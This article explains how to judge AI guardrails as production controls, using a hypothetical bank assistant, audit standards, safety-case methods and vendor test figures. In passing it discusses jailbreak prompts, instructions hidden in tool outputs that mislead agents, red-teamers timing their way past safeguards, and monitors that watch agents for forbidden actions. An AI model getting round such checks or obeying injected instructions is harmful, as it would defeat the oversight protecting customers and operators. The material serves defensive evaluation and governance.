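# Evaluating AI Guardrails as Production Controls: Evidence, Monitoring, Incident Response and Design Review

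## What is an AI guardrail, and what makes it a production control?

An AI guardrail is a check, separate from an AI model's own judgement, that inspects what people send to the model, what the model writes back, or what the model is about to do. When the check finds something that the organisation's policy forbids, it can block, change or redirect it. Companies mostly put guardrails around large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which answer in text, and AI agents, which can also operate other software, for instance to make a payment.

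Guardrails exist because nobody knows how to make such a model perfectly well behaved. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski describe how a team under time pressure usually takes a powerful general-purpose model and adds filters on top. The team does not have to retrain the model, it can update the filters separately, and it can use one set of filters for many products. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski work for Luminos.AI, an AI-governance vendor, so they have a commercial interest in their conclusion that guardrails alone leave a company exposed. But the questions they want legal teams to ask are good ones: which risks the guardrails miss, how consistent they are, what evidence exists that they work, and what happens when they fail. Auditors have long asked much the same about the safeguards in a payroll or a ledger, and most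 of their vocabulary also applies to guardrails.

### One request, from question to log

A bank's AI assistant might answer customers' questions about balances and make payments and transfers. Suppose a customer tells it that his mother is in hospital and her rent is due, and asks how much is in her account. The bank's policy forbids disclosing one person's account details to another without recorded authority, and the bank has no such record for him.

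His message reaches the guardrail before it reaches the model. The guardrail's detector, often a small AI model called a classifier, compares the message with the bank's policy and gives it a score, say 0.83 on a scale where 1 means a certain violation. The bank has set a threshold of 0.70, and the guardrail acts on any message that scores above it. Here, the action is to block the message. The customer then gets the fallback, which is the response the bank has arranged for blocked requests. In this case, it is a sentence explaining that the assistant can discuss only his own accounts, and a button that connects him to a member of staff. Finally, the system logs the event.

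Products vary at each of these steps. Microsoft's threshold setting for violent or hateful content can be confusing. "Low" flags everything from low severity upwards and "high" flags only the most severe material, so a manager who asks for "high", thinking it the cautious choice, gets the filter that blocks least. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation for a software developers' toolkit, lists actions besides blocking. The check can redact part of a message, make the model try again, or hold an agent's action until a person approves it.

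*Persona Guardrail* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a guardrail in commercial use, which Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues built for Uber's customer-facing agents. The detector outputs a single word, allow or block, rather than a graded score, and the team adjusts its behaviour mainly by rewriting the policy it works from. The system rejects prompts above a length limit, which make up 2.1% of Uber's traffic, without sending them to the detector. For every interaction, it logs the decision, the agent concerned, which check ran, the policy version in force, the time taken and the final outcome. Without the policy version, nobody could later establish which rules the guardrail was applying when something went wrong.

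How much a detector catches depends heavily on the instructions its owner writes for it. Pal and colleagues ran the same classifier with different instructions on a test set of synthetic conversations. With only a general description of the agent's job, it caught 92.6% of outright attacks but 57.3% of requests that were harmless in themselves but outside the agent's job. A list of permitted kinds of request raised the second figure to 83.3%, and one revision of the wording raised it to 93.5%. With only a list of forbidden things, the figure was 14.5%. Burt and colleagues' criticism that guardrails stop only obvious problems therefore applies more to a generic filter than to one with a carefully written scope. But a list of permitted topics will still miss their harder cases, such as wrong financial advice that sounds plausible, because financial advice is within a bank assistant's scope.

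### Where the check sits

A guardrail can check the customer's message before it reaches the model, or check the model's draft reply before the customer sees it. Checking the message first is cheap because the bank doesn't pay for an answer to a request it was always going to refuse, but this check can't take the model's answer into account. A check on the draft reply can catch a leak even when the question that produced it was innocent.

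The third place is before a tool call, when an agent instructs other software to do something, such as send a transfer, change an address or close an account. Microsoft offers a check here, and another on what the tool returns, because outside material can contain instructions meant to mislead the agent. Microsoft still labels both checks as previews, and its guardrails cover only agents built in its own agent service.

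The first question to ask about any assistant that can act is whether a guardrail checks its tool calls before they run. Uber's guardrail does not. Pal and colleagues say their results do not establish protection against unauthorised actions between the customer's message and the final reply, and they list checking tool calls as future work. At the bank, the same design could stop the assistant from writing "I have sent £900 to that account", but only after the money had gone.

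### Trained refusals and access permissions

Two other things keep an assistant in line, and people often count them as guardrails.

The first is the model's own training. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a company can add written instructions about what to refuse. Neither counts as a guardrail here, because both depend on the judgement of the model that needs checking. The distinction matters when reading a vendor's results. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports a test of a company chatbot on 215 interactions. With all three of NVIDIA's guardrail products switched on, the system dealt correctly with 98.9% of policy violations. With only the model and its written instructions, it dealt correctly with 75%. In this small test by the seller, then, most of the 98.9% came from the model and its instructions.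 If the company replaces the model, that 75% may rise or fall even though the guardrails haven't changed.

Access permissions fix what the assistant can reach. For example, its login to the bank's systems might open only the accounts of the customer who is signed in. If the bank had built it that way, the son's question about his mother's balance could not have produced a leak, however he phrased it and whatever score the detector gave. A permission involves no estimate, so it is the stronger protection where it can do the job. But the customer is entitled to move his own money, and no permission can distinguish a transfer he wants from one a fraudster has talked him into. Telling them apart takes judgement, which will sometimes be wrong.

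### The four outcomes of a check

Each time the guardrail checks a request, one of four things happens.

| | The request violates policy | The request is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **The guardrail blocks it** | Caught violation (true positive) | Wrongly blocked customer (false positive) |
| **The guardrail lets it through** | Miss (false negative) | Correctly served customer (true negative) |

The rates that vendors and engineers quote all come from this table. The catch rate, which technical papers call recall, is the share of real violations in the left-hand column that the guardrail blocked. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests in the right-hand column that it blocked. Precision is the share of everything blocked, the top row, that was really a violation. The base rate is the left-hand column's share of all traffic, which measures how common violations are regardless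 of what the guardrail does.

Documents use different names for the same metrics. Pal and colleagues report a "false-approved rate", the share of all violations that the guardrail misses, so a false-approved rate of 5% means a catch rate of 95%. Their "false-blocked rate" is the false-positive rate.

Describing a guardrail takes more than one of these figures. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a mathematical paper on the limits of such checks, illustrates this with two extreme cases: a guard that blocks every output, and so never misses a forbidden one, and a guard that passes every output, and so never stops a permitted one. Both are useless, yet each would get a perfect score in one column of the table.

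Choosing a guardrail means balancing missed attacks against wrongly blocked requests, and speed complicates the choice because the customer waits while the check runs. Uber wanted nine out of ten checks to finish within a tenth of a second. Of the models its engineers tried, the fastest wrongly blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests. The one they chose approved at least 99% of legitimate requests, but it let through 15% of one set of attack messages, compared with 7% for a slower candidate. Uber accepted more missed attacks in exchange for fewer wrongly blocked requests and a quicker reply. That may well be right for booking rides, but a bank might choose differently, and somebody senior should know that engineers are making the choice.

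Someone has to decide which column of the table each request belongs in, and that decision affects the measured false-positive rate. Pal and colleagues included 180 mixed messages in their test, each combining an ordinary request with a forbidden one. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. For the same guardrail decisions, the false-positive rate for the whole test was 3.6% when the researchers counted the mixed messages as violations and 17.1% when they counted them as legitimate.

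### What auditors mean by a control

A guardrail is a piece of software, but a control is something an organisation relies on, and it needs more than software. The term "control" has a settled meaning in *AS 2201*, the standard that auditors of US listed companies follow when they examine controls over financial reporting. The standard comes from those auditors' regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It concerns misstated accounts, and a bank doesn't have to apply it to a chatbot, but its ideas transfer easily.

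A control starts with an objective, which the PCAOB defines as a specific target against which to evaluate the control. A guardrail's objective could be "The assistant does not disclose one customer's account details to another." "Keep the assistant safe" is not specific enough, because no test could show that the guardrail had failed to meet it.

A guardrail also needs an owner. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, makes management responsible for an organisation's controls in its *Federal Internal Control Standards* and does not count outside auditors as part of the control system. By the same reasoning, a bank that buys its guardrail from a supplier is still responsible for it. The owner should be a named person who understands the guardrail and can get it changed. The PCAOB considers a control deficient when the person performing it lacks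 the authority or competence to do so effectively.

A preventive control stops an error from happening, and a detective control finds it afterwards. A guardrail that blocks a transfer is preventive, while a weekly review of past conversations is detective. Software settings can turn one into the other. For models, though not for agents, Microsoft lets customers choose between "annotate and block" and "annotate" alone. The second option labels the violation but lets it pass. Unless the surrounding application acts on the label, the guardrail is then a detective control at best, and only if somebody looks at the labels.

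The remaining two terms, design effectiveness and operating effectiveness, matter most in an audit. A control's design is effective if the control would meet its objective when run exactly as described, and its operation is effective if it did run that way. Suppose the bank wants to prevent unauthorised transfers but checks only messages and replies. The design is ineffective because the guardrail could run flawlessly and still not stop a single transfer. If the bank instead has a sound check before each transfer, but an engineer switched it off during a busy week in March and forgot about it, the design is effective but the operation is not.

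GAO separately treats a fault that falls between these two, in which a well-designed control is put in place incorrectly. For example, according to Microsoft's documentation, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. A team could test the model's guardrail thoroughly, assign the agent a weaker one, and go live with protection that nobody had tested.

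The PCAOB's rules of evidence are stricter than most discussion of AI safety. Asking staff whether a control works is never enough by itself. Watching it run gives better evidence, inspecting the records is better still, and repeating the check independently is usually best. Auditors must also test a control directly rather than conclude that it is effective because no errors have turned up. A year without a scandal is therefore weak evidence that the bank's guardrail works, since the guardrail does not detect its own misses. A control can still be effective if it fails now and then, which matters for AI guardrails because they work by estimate.

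Guardrails are automated, and the PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than ones that depend on a person, provided that the IT around them is sound. But guardrails also make judgements constantly, and the PCAOB treats the significance of the judgements a control involves as a factor in its risk. It would therefore be a mistake to examine a guardrail as lightly as auditors can examine a program that adds up invoices.

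### One date or a whole period

Business readers may already know the difference between a control's design and its operation from SOC 2 reports, which are independent auditors' reports on service providers' controls. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a specific date, as the accounting firm KLR explains. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a specified period. Auditors base that opinion on random samples from across the period, according to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*.

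The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of a company whose rule is to cancel people's access when they leave. For Type 1, the auditor checks whether the rule and the procedure exist and make sense. For Type 2, the auditor samples the people who left during the period and confirms from the tickets that someone cancelled their access.

For the bank's guardrail, the first type of evidence would be the written policy, the threshold and the configuration as they stood on, say, 1 March. The second type would need a sample of requests from March to August, with the log entry for each and a fresh judgement of whether the guardrail's decision was correct. If the bank changed the detector in June, it would need to produce two sets of results, because GAO calls for a separate evaluation of each control when substantially different controls operated at different times within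 the period.

A supplier's SOC 2 report, even a Type 2, is not enough to show that its guardrail is a production control. The auditor's opinion covers the controls stated in the supplier's description of its system, according to a comparison of report types hosted by the Department of Labor (2022). If that description leaves out the guardrail, the auditor has given no opinion on it.

### The bank in numbers

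The bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day. Of these, 100 violate policy by trying to see other people's accounts, obtain credentials, or send money without the account holder's authorisation. The guardrail has a catch rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Its objective is to stop those violations before they take effect, and its owner is the bank's head of digital services.

The bank is invented, but its guardrail performs about as well as good guardrails in published reports. Pal and colleagues measured a catch rate of 95.3% and a false-positive rate of 3.6% on their test set. Uber reports that in live use the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests and misses fewer than 2% of violations.

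The base rates differ enormously. About half of the messages in Uber's main test were violations, and precision was 96.3%, so nearly every blocked message was a violation. At the bank, only 100 messages in a million are violations. A guardrail with the same catch rate and false-positive rate will have much lower precision there, and the bank's head of digital services should ask for that figure before approving the launch.

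## What should leaders require the guardrail's owner to claim?

Leaders should ask the guardrail's owner for a written claim that a reviewer could show to be false. "We have guardrails" does not meet this standard, because it would be true even if a bank's guardrail stopped one attack in ten, or covered the website but not the mobile app.

To be testable, the claim has to name the prohibited behaviour, the people who might attempt it, the traffic the guardrail covers, a minimum catch rate, a maximum false-positive rate, a period and the assumptions behind all of these. For the bank's assistant, the head of digital services might write:

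> From 1 March to 31 August, the guardrail will check every message, draft reply and tool call that the customer assistant handles on the website and in the mobile app. It will stop at least 95% of attempts in each of three categories before they take effect: seeing another person's account, obtaining credentials, and sending money without the account holder's authorisation. It will stop no more than 1% of legitimate requests. The claim covers customers who ask for something they are not allowed to have, fraudsters using their own or a stolen login, and instructions hidden in documents that the assistant reads. It does not cover bank staff or anyone who has broken into the bank's systems. The bank assumes that the model, detector, threshold and policy wording remain as they were in February's tests, that about 100 in every million requests are violations, and that no reliable bypass is in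 circulation. If any of these changes, the head of digital services will bring the claim back for review.

The claim applies the 95% to each behaviour separately because a single overall figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that 90 of the day's 100 violations are attempts to look at other people's accounts and 10 are unauthorised transfers. A guardrail that stopped all 90 account attempts but only 5 of the transfers would have an overall catch rate of 95%, even though half of the unauthorised transfers would succeed.

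The claim includes an assumption about the number of violations because harm increases as attacks become more common, even if the guardrail's catch rate stays the same. At 1,000 violations a day, the bank's guardrail could meet its target exactly and let through 50 a day instead of 5.

The bank should also set its minimum catch rate before anyone sees the test results, based on the losses it could bear. Otherwise the owner will be tempted to set the minimum at whatever the guardrail scored.

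### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable AI models at any time. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers who need to stop people from misusing such models. The Institute uses the term "safeguards", which is wider than "guardrails" because it also covers controls on who can use the system.

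A developer begins by stating what the safeguards must achieve. Most companies already have a usage policy, whose rules the Institute suggests rewriting as requirements on the system. "Users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so. This shifts responsibility from the customer, who is at fault for breaking the bank's terms of use, to the bank, which fails to meet its own requirement if a customer gets past the guardrail. The Institute also recommends stating who the safeguards are meant to stop and any assumptions.

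The next part is a plan that lists the safeguards. Some, like the bank's guardrail, prevent people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Others, such as login checks, keep people out altogether. The Institute adds a category for maintenance, which at the bank would include the routine for updating the detector when staff discover a new bypass. This category is easy to leave blank on launch day, when nothing has gone wrong yet. The Institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not everyone needs to see all of them. A guardrail supplier may well use that argument, but the bank's reviewer still needs enough detail to judge the claim.

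The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough. This evidence can come from red-teaming, in which skilled people try to defeat the safeguards, from running the system on existing sets of test requests, or from automated attacks. The Institute wants outside parties to produce some of this evidence or to assess the developer's.

The fourth step is a plan for repeating the assessment, because people keep finding new ways round safeguards that were sound at launch. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, writes down why, and ideally shows the reasoning to outsiders who can criticise it. A guardrail with excellent test results but no plan for retesting should therefore not pass.

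### From testers' effort to expected harm

These steps do not specify how good a test result has to be. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* asks what to measure and what threshold would correspond to an acceptable risk. Its answer is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a developer can argue either that the model is incapable of the harm or that specific measures keep the harm in check. The bank's assistant can send money, so the bank has to make the second argument.

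*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical developer's argument from start to finish. The developer's main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money.

The first piece of evidence is how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts draw up a set of harmful requests, and testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each tester gets through and how long it takes. Because bans would interrupt the testing, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds time to their totals. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the bans.

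A risk model then uses these hours to estimate harm. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a would-be fraudster needs a chatbot's help with 20 requests and can get through two an hour. Without safeguards, that takes ten hours. If the testers needed 90 hours to get 20 such requests past the safeguards, the work now takes 100 hours. Of 50 people who start each year, perhaps 25 would put in ten hours, but only one would put in 100. If anyone who finishes has a 40% chance of success, and each success costs its victims £100,000, the safeguards reduce the expected harm from £1 million a year to £40,000. The developer subtracts any harm these people would have done without the chatbot, because the claim is only about what the chatbot adds. Clymer and colleagues' model does this for every possible length of time, not just two, and multiplies the number of attempts by the average chance of success and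 the damage per success.

After launch, testers keep looking for weaknesses, including ones that other people have published or put up for sale, and the developer keeps updating the risk model with the results. If the model predicts that harm will exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a bypass that suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. But they describe the one-month deadline as arbitrary, and the three-month result depends on their example values.

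Clymer and colleagues also call their risk model a toy and its inputs highly uncertain. Much of the evidence in the case is expert judgement that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model's assumptions and inputs are cautious. A figure such as £40,000 is only as reliable as those judgements. The main advantage for a reviewer is that the argument is divided into separate sub-claims. Someone who doubts that the tested safeguards matched those in live use can challenge that sub-claim and see what depends on it.

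### What an ordinary company can use

The bank can use almost the same form of argument. It can break its claim into parts with evidence for each, decide before launch what measurement would make it switch off payments, and keep measuring after launch. Clymer and colleagues also suggest practising the response before launch, which a bank could easily do.

The risk model transfers less well to the bank. It concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The bank faces professional fraudsters, as well as people like the son asking about his mother's rent, who will send one message and mean no harm. The bank also could not comfortably subtract the harm that would have happened anyway, because an assistant that reveals the mother's balance has failed her even if a fraudster could have found the figure elsewhere.

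Speed is a bigger obstacle. Clymer and colleagues say that the kind of case they describe is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open problem. One transfer is enough to empty an account. If a bypass defeated the bank's guardrail completely and the bank took a month to respond, about 3,000 violations would get through even if the number of attempts didn't rise. The bank needs a response deadline of minutes or hours. It also has fewer remedies than a model developer. The developer in the example retrains both the assistant and its classifiers every day on newly discovered attacks, while a bank that buys its model can usually change only the parts around it.

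Measuring effort is still worthwhile, because a catch rate describes single attempts and a fraudster can try again. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who makes 14 attempts is more likely than not to succeed at least once. If the bank locks an account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 14%. People learn from each refusal, so real attempts are not independent and the true figures could be worse. The head of digital services should therefore report both the share of attempts the guardrail stopped and how long skilled testers needed to get an unauthorised transfer through.

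### The coverage map

Even a well-written claim covers only the behaviour it names. A coverage map is a table that lists everything the organisation fears from the system, next to the guardrail or other control that deals with it, so that the gaps are visible. The bank's might begin like this:

| Risk | Guardrail check | Other control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer sees another person's account | Message and reply | None; the assistant's login opens every account | Up to 5% of attempts |
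| Fraudster sends money from a stolen login | Before each transfer | Login security; account lock | Up to 5% of attempts |
| Assistant gives plausible but wrong advice about a loan | None | Staff read a weekly sample | Nearly all replies |
| Assistant promises terms the bank does not offer | Reply, for fee waivers only | None | Every other promise |
| Assistant serves one group of customers worse than others | None | None | Everything |

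Burt and colleagues explain why the lower rows tend to be empty. Guardrails look for categories of content defined in advance, whereas legal liability often depends on context. Misleading advice from an assistant can create the same liability as advice from an employee, and a decision can have a discriminatory effect that nobody intended, even if no filter would flag its wording. Their article is an opinion piece without test data, and a carefully written policy, such as the fee-waiver check in the table, can catch more than the simple filters they mostly have in mind. But the last row strongly supports their argument. A guardrail that judges one conversation at a time can't detect that the assistant gives shorter, less helpful answers to customers who write in imperfect English, because each answer may be acceptable by itself and somebody has to compare thousands of conversations to find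 the pattern.

More red-teaming wouldn't fill these rows either. Burt and colleagues point out that red-teaming concentrates on people trying to break a system, and so misses most of the risks in ordinary use. The Institute's five steps have the same limitation because they address misuse, and a customer who asks a sensible question about a loan and gets a wrong answer hasn't misused anything.

For each gap, the bank can add a control, stop the assistant from doing that kind of work, or accept the risk. The map leaves out any risk nobody thought to list, so the engineers shouldn't draw it up alone. The bank's lawyers and complaints staff will know of failures the engineers have never seen. Clymer and colleagues' example has a similar weak point. It depends on a claim that the assistant can't add serious risk by any route other than the one examined, and the evidence for that claim is again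 expert assessment.

### Who decides, and who signs

Many companies have made somebody responsible for AI risk in general without settling who answers for a particular failure. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* reports a September 2026 Censuswide survey of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Of these executives, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But they disagreed about who was responsible when an AI agent caused harm, and the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer, came from just 17%.

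In the same survey, 80% said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, and 40% of those organisations changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. These are executives' own reports, not an audit, as Market Business News cautions. "Incident" includes agent failures and faulty decisions as well as security breaches. A company that left its policy alone may have fixed the software or retrained its staff, and an incident that reaches the board may even show that staff are reporting problems properly.

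A separate IBM survey bears more directly on who may decide what. For *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026), IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior AI leaders in 33 geographies between April and June 2026. While 73% had defined where human oversight was non-negotiable, only 61% said that "AI decision rights" were clearly defined and consistently applied.

ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* gives a more striking version for Britain, where 42% of AI leaders say their organisations do not clearly define or consistently apply AI guardrails. IBM's global announcement refers to decision rights, and TechRadar's *Chief AI Officers are now a common sight in businesses* presents the matching 58% as a measure of human oversight. ITPro probably used "guardrails" loosely to mean rules about AI, so quoting the figure as a finding about filters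 would be a mistake. Only 100 of the respondents were British, so the figure could be off by about ten percentage points even if the sample was random.

IBM's surveys also differ on how common unclear ownership is. In IBM's *Where AI breaks or breaks through*, seven in ten of 1,000 senior executives report unclear decision rights and fuzzy accountability, far more than the 39% of AI leaders who did not call their decision rights clear and consistent. The questions and samples differ, and people who run AI programmes may rate their own arrangements favourably. IBM also sells AI technology and consulting, so it benefits when executives worry about governance. BSI, the British standards body, likewise finds limited evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners of AI, though it has its own interest because it sells certification. These surveys justify asking who owns a guardrail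 rather than assuming someone does, but they do not show how often guardrails fail.

At the bank, three people should have separate roles in the decision. The head of digital services owns the guardrail and makes the claim. A reviewer who does not report to the owner tries to show that the claim is false, and records whether the evidence supports it. The executive who runs retail banking, and would answer for any losses, then decides whether to accept the residual risk. The owner shouldn't make that decision, because the owner usually wants to launch. The reviewer shouldn't either, because someone who has accepted a risk has a reason to play down later evidence that it is larger than they thought.

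The executive should accept the risk in writing, with numbers that include an estimate of what it could cost, because an agreed risk limit means little without one. In IBM's survey of executives in Europe and the Middle East, 56% said that when AI deployment outpaced governance they carried on "within agreed risk limits", yet only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance.

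For the bank, the document would state that up to 5 violations a day may get through, or 920 over the 184 days of the claim, and that the guardrail may wrongly stop about 10,000 legitimate requests a day. It would list the gaps in the coverage map that the bank has accepted, including the wrong loan advice. It would expire on 31 August, or earlier if one of the claim's assumptions failed. An executive unwilling to sign for 920 violations can ask for a better guardrail or launch the assistant without the power to make payments.

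## Which measurements show that a guardrail works?

To work out how a guardrail will affect a day's traffic, the bank needs the catch rate, the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is how common violations are. Sales material often leaves out the base rate, although it can matter more than the other two.

### An ordinary day at the bank

With a catch rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the guardrail divides the day's requests like this:

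| | Violations | Legitimate requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| **Let through** | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 95 divided by 10,094, or about 0.9%. For every violation it stops, the guardrail also stops about 105 legitimate requests.

The guardrail is performing as claimed. Legitimate requests outnumber violations by about 10,000 to one, so wrongly blocking 1% of them produces far more blocks than catching 95% of the violations. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce wrong blocks to about 1,000 a day and raise precision to about 8.7%. Raising the catch rate to 100% instead would leave precision at only about 1%.

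A guardrail with low precision can be worth having. This one reduces successful violations from 100 a day to 5, and a customer who gets a polite message and a button to reach a member of staff may not mind much. But low precision limits how the bank can respond to a block. Reviewing every block for two minutes would take staff 336 hours a day, or about 45 full-time people. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, five people could do it. Freezing an account after a single block would be indefensible at either rate. Even three blocks in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because a customer whose honest question sets off the detector will probably rephrase it and set it off again.

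Precision figures in research papers also depend on how common bad cases are. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors that watch AI agents for forbidden actions. The best one caught 95.4% of the bad cases with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. In that test, 8.1% of cases were bad, a share the paper treats as realistic, and the monitor's precision was about 60%. With the bank's share of 0.01%, the same monitor would have a precision of about 0.17%.

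### What "95% accurate" leaves out

A supplier who says a guardrail is "95% accurate" might mean its catch rate, its precision or the share of all its decisions that were right. The third is the usual technical meaning and the least useful when violations are rare. By that measure, the bank's guardrail is 99.0% accurate, but a guardrail that never blocked anything would be 99.99% accurate, because it would be wrong about only 100 requests in a million.

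In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) tested detectors on 607 Chinese-language questions and attacks concerning law and compliance. A conventional detector used for comparison was 95.39% accurate. It wrongly blocked 5.9% of the legitimate questions and missed 3.8% of the violations. If it performed the same way at the bank, it would catch 96 violations a day and stop about 59,000 legitimate requests. An executive told only that it was 95% accurate could not distinguish it from a detector that stopped 1,000 legitimate requests a day.

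### Setting the threshold by cost

The bank can lower its threshold to catch more violations or raise it to block fewer legitimate requests. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Take one request that has a probability p of being a violation. If the guardrail blocks it, the bank loses something only if the request was legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong block. If the guardrail lets it through, the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when

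> p > c_block / (c_block + c_miss)

where c_block is the cost of a wrong block and c_miss is the cost of a miss. If a wrong block costs the bank £5 in staff time and annoyance, and a miss costs £5,000, the threshold is 5/5,005, or about 0.1%. The guardrail should block a request that is 99.8% likely to be innocent.

The threshold is strict because of the costs, and the bank can change them. A missed request to see someone's balance might cost £200 instead of £5,000, which would raise the threshold for that kind of request to about 2.4%. A gentler fallback lowers the threshold. If the assistant asked the customer to confirm a payment with one tap, at a cost of perhaps 20p, the threshold would be 0.004%. The average request at the bank is already riskier than that, so the bank might reasonably ask customers to confirm nearly every payment.

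The harm from each kind of error is hard to estimate, and engineers shouldn't estimate it alone. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guardrail adapted to a local language setting, reports from field experience that false positives can badly degrade the user's experience and raise maintenance costs. Other organisations may weigh the errors the opposite way to the bank. Chen counts a wrong block as worse than a miss in deciding which requests a fast detector should pass to a slower one, which could suit a service that answers legal questions.

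The formula works only if the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the real frequency of violations. For example, about one in a thousand requests scored at 0.001 should be a violation. Many detectors are poorly calibrated. The conventional detector in Chen's test had an average gap of 13.1 percentage points between its stated confidence and how often it was right. His own detector reduced the gap to 1.1 points, which is still more than ten times the bank's threshold of 0.1%.

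Scores that are well calibrated on a test set can also be badly wrong at the bank. In Chen's set, 61% of the items were violations. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated for that mixture, and the bank's violations and legitimate requests resemble those in the set. After correcting for how rare violations are at the bank, a score of 0.70 means only about a one in 6,600 chance that the request is a violation. The bank's costs justify blocking at one in 1,000, which corresponds to a score of about 0.94. A threshold such as 0.70 therefore can't be interpreted until someone has compared the scores with labelled requests from the bank's own traffic. Near a threshold of one in 1,000, that takes thousands of labelled requests, since 3,000 would contain only about three violations.

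*TWGuard* notes that guardrails built on language models usually give a verdict at a fixed threshold, without an adjustable score. It recovered a score from the probability that the model assigned to the first token of its answer, so a buyer can ask whether the supplier makes that probability available.

### Three cloud platforms, at the bank's prices

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in guardrails of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems and so benefits if readers find the built-in guardrails inadequate. The researchers turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting and sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones, using the same underlying model throughout.

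The first two columns of figures below are Unit 42's results for the checks on incoming messages. The other columns apply those rates to the bank's traffic, counting £5 for each wrong block and £5,000 for each miss.

| | Malicious prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Bank's misses per day | Bank's wrong blocks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No guardrail** | None | None | 100 | 0 | £500,000 |
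| **Platform 1** | 65 of 123 (53%) | 0.1% | 47 | 1,000 | £240,000 |
| **Platform 2** | 112 of 123 (91%) | 0.6% | 9 | 6,000 | £75,000 |
| **Platform 3** | 114 of 123 (about 92%) | 13.1% | 7 | 131,000 | £690,000 |

Platform 3 has the best catch rate, but at these prices it would cost the bank more than having no guardrail. It stopped two more malicious prompts than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless ones. Platform 3 would be cheaper than Platform 2 only if each wrong block cost less than about 6.5p.

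The bank couldn't choose a supplier from this table, even if it knew the names. Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025, and the products may have changed since. The researchers took the malicious prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks and kept only those that had already worked elsewhere, so none of them attempts to steal money from a bank account. The harmless prompts covered photography, general knowledge, mathematics and computer code. Of the 131 that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions, which few people ask their bank. A guardrail customer might also never use the strictest setting.

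The checks on replies stopped only two harmful responses on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. In many cases, the model had already refused and left these checks with nothing to stop, so the low counts do not show that the checks were useless.

### What each extra layer adds

A buyer can also ask what each additional check contributes. NVIDIA measured this in its chatbot test by adding its products one at a time.

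| Configuration | Policy violations handled correctly | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| **Model and written instructions only** | 75.0% | 0.91 seconds |
| **Plus content check** | 83.0% | 1.29 seconds |
| **Plus jailbreak check** | 89.1% | 1.36 seconds |
| **Plus topic check** | 98.9% | 1.44 seconds |

The three checks together make the average reply about half a second slower. The content check causes most of that delay, and the other two add less than a tenth of a second each. A customer asking about a mortgage would probably accept a half-second delay, although Uber allowed only a tenth of a second for its own check.

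NVIDIA, which sells all three products, gives no false-positive rate for any configuration, so these results don't show how often the checks block legitimate requests. If each check wrongly blocked a different 1% of legitimate requests, the bank would turn away about 30,000 a day instead of 10,000. A topic check is especially likely to block legitimate questions because its results depend on what counts as off-topic.

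NVIDIA also reports results for only one order of adding the layers. The topic check might also have stopped some of the violations that the content check stopped, so the table cannot show which product the bank could do without. The whole test had 215 interactions, so changing one verdict would move a percentage by at least about half a point.

### How many tests are enough

If a guardrail stops all 300 violations that testers try, its true miss rate could still be above zero. A guardrail that misses one attempt in 500 would pass the same test more often than not.

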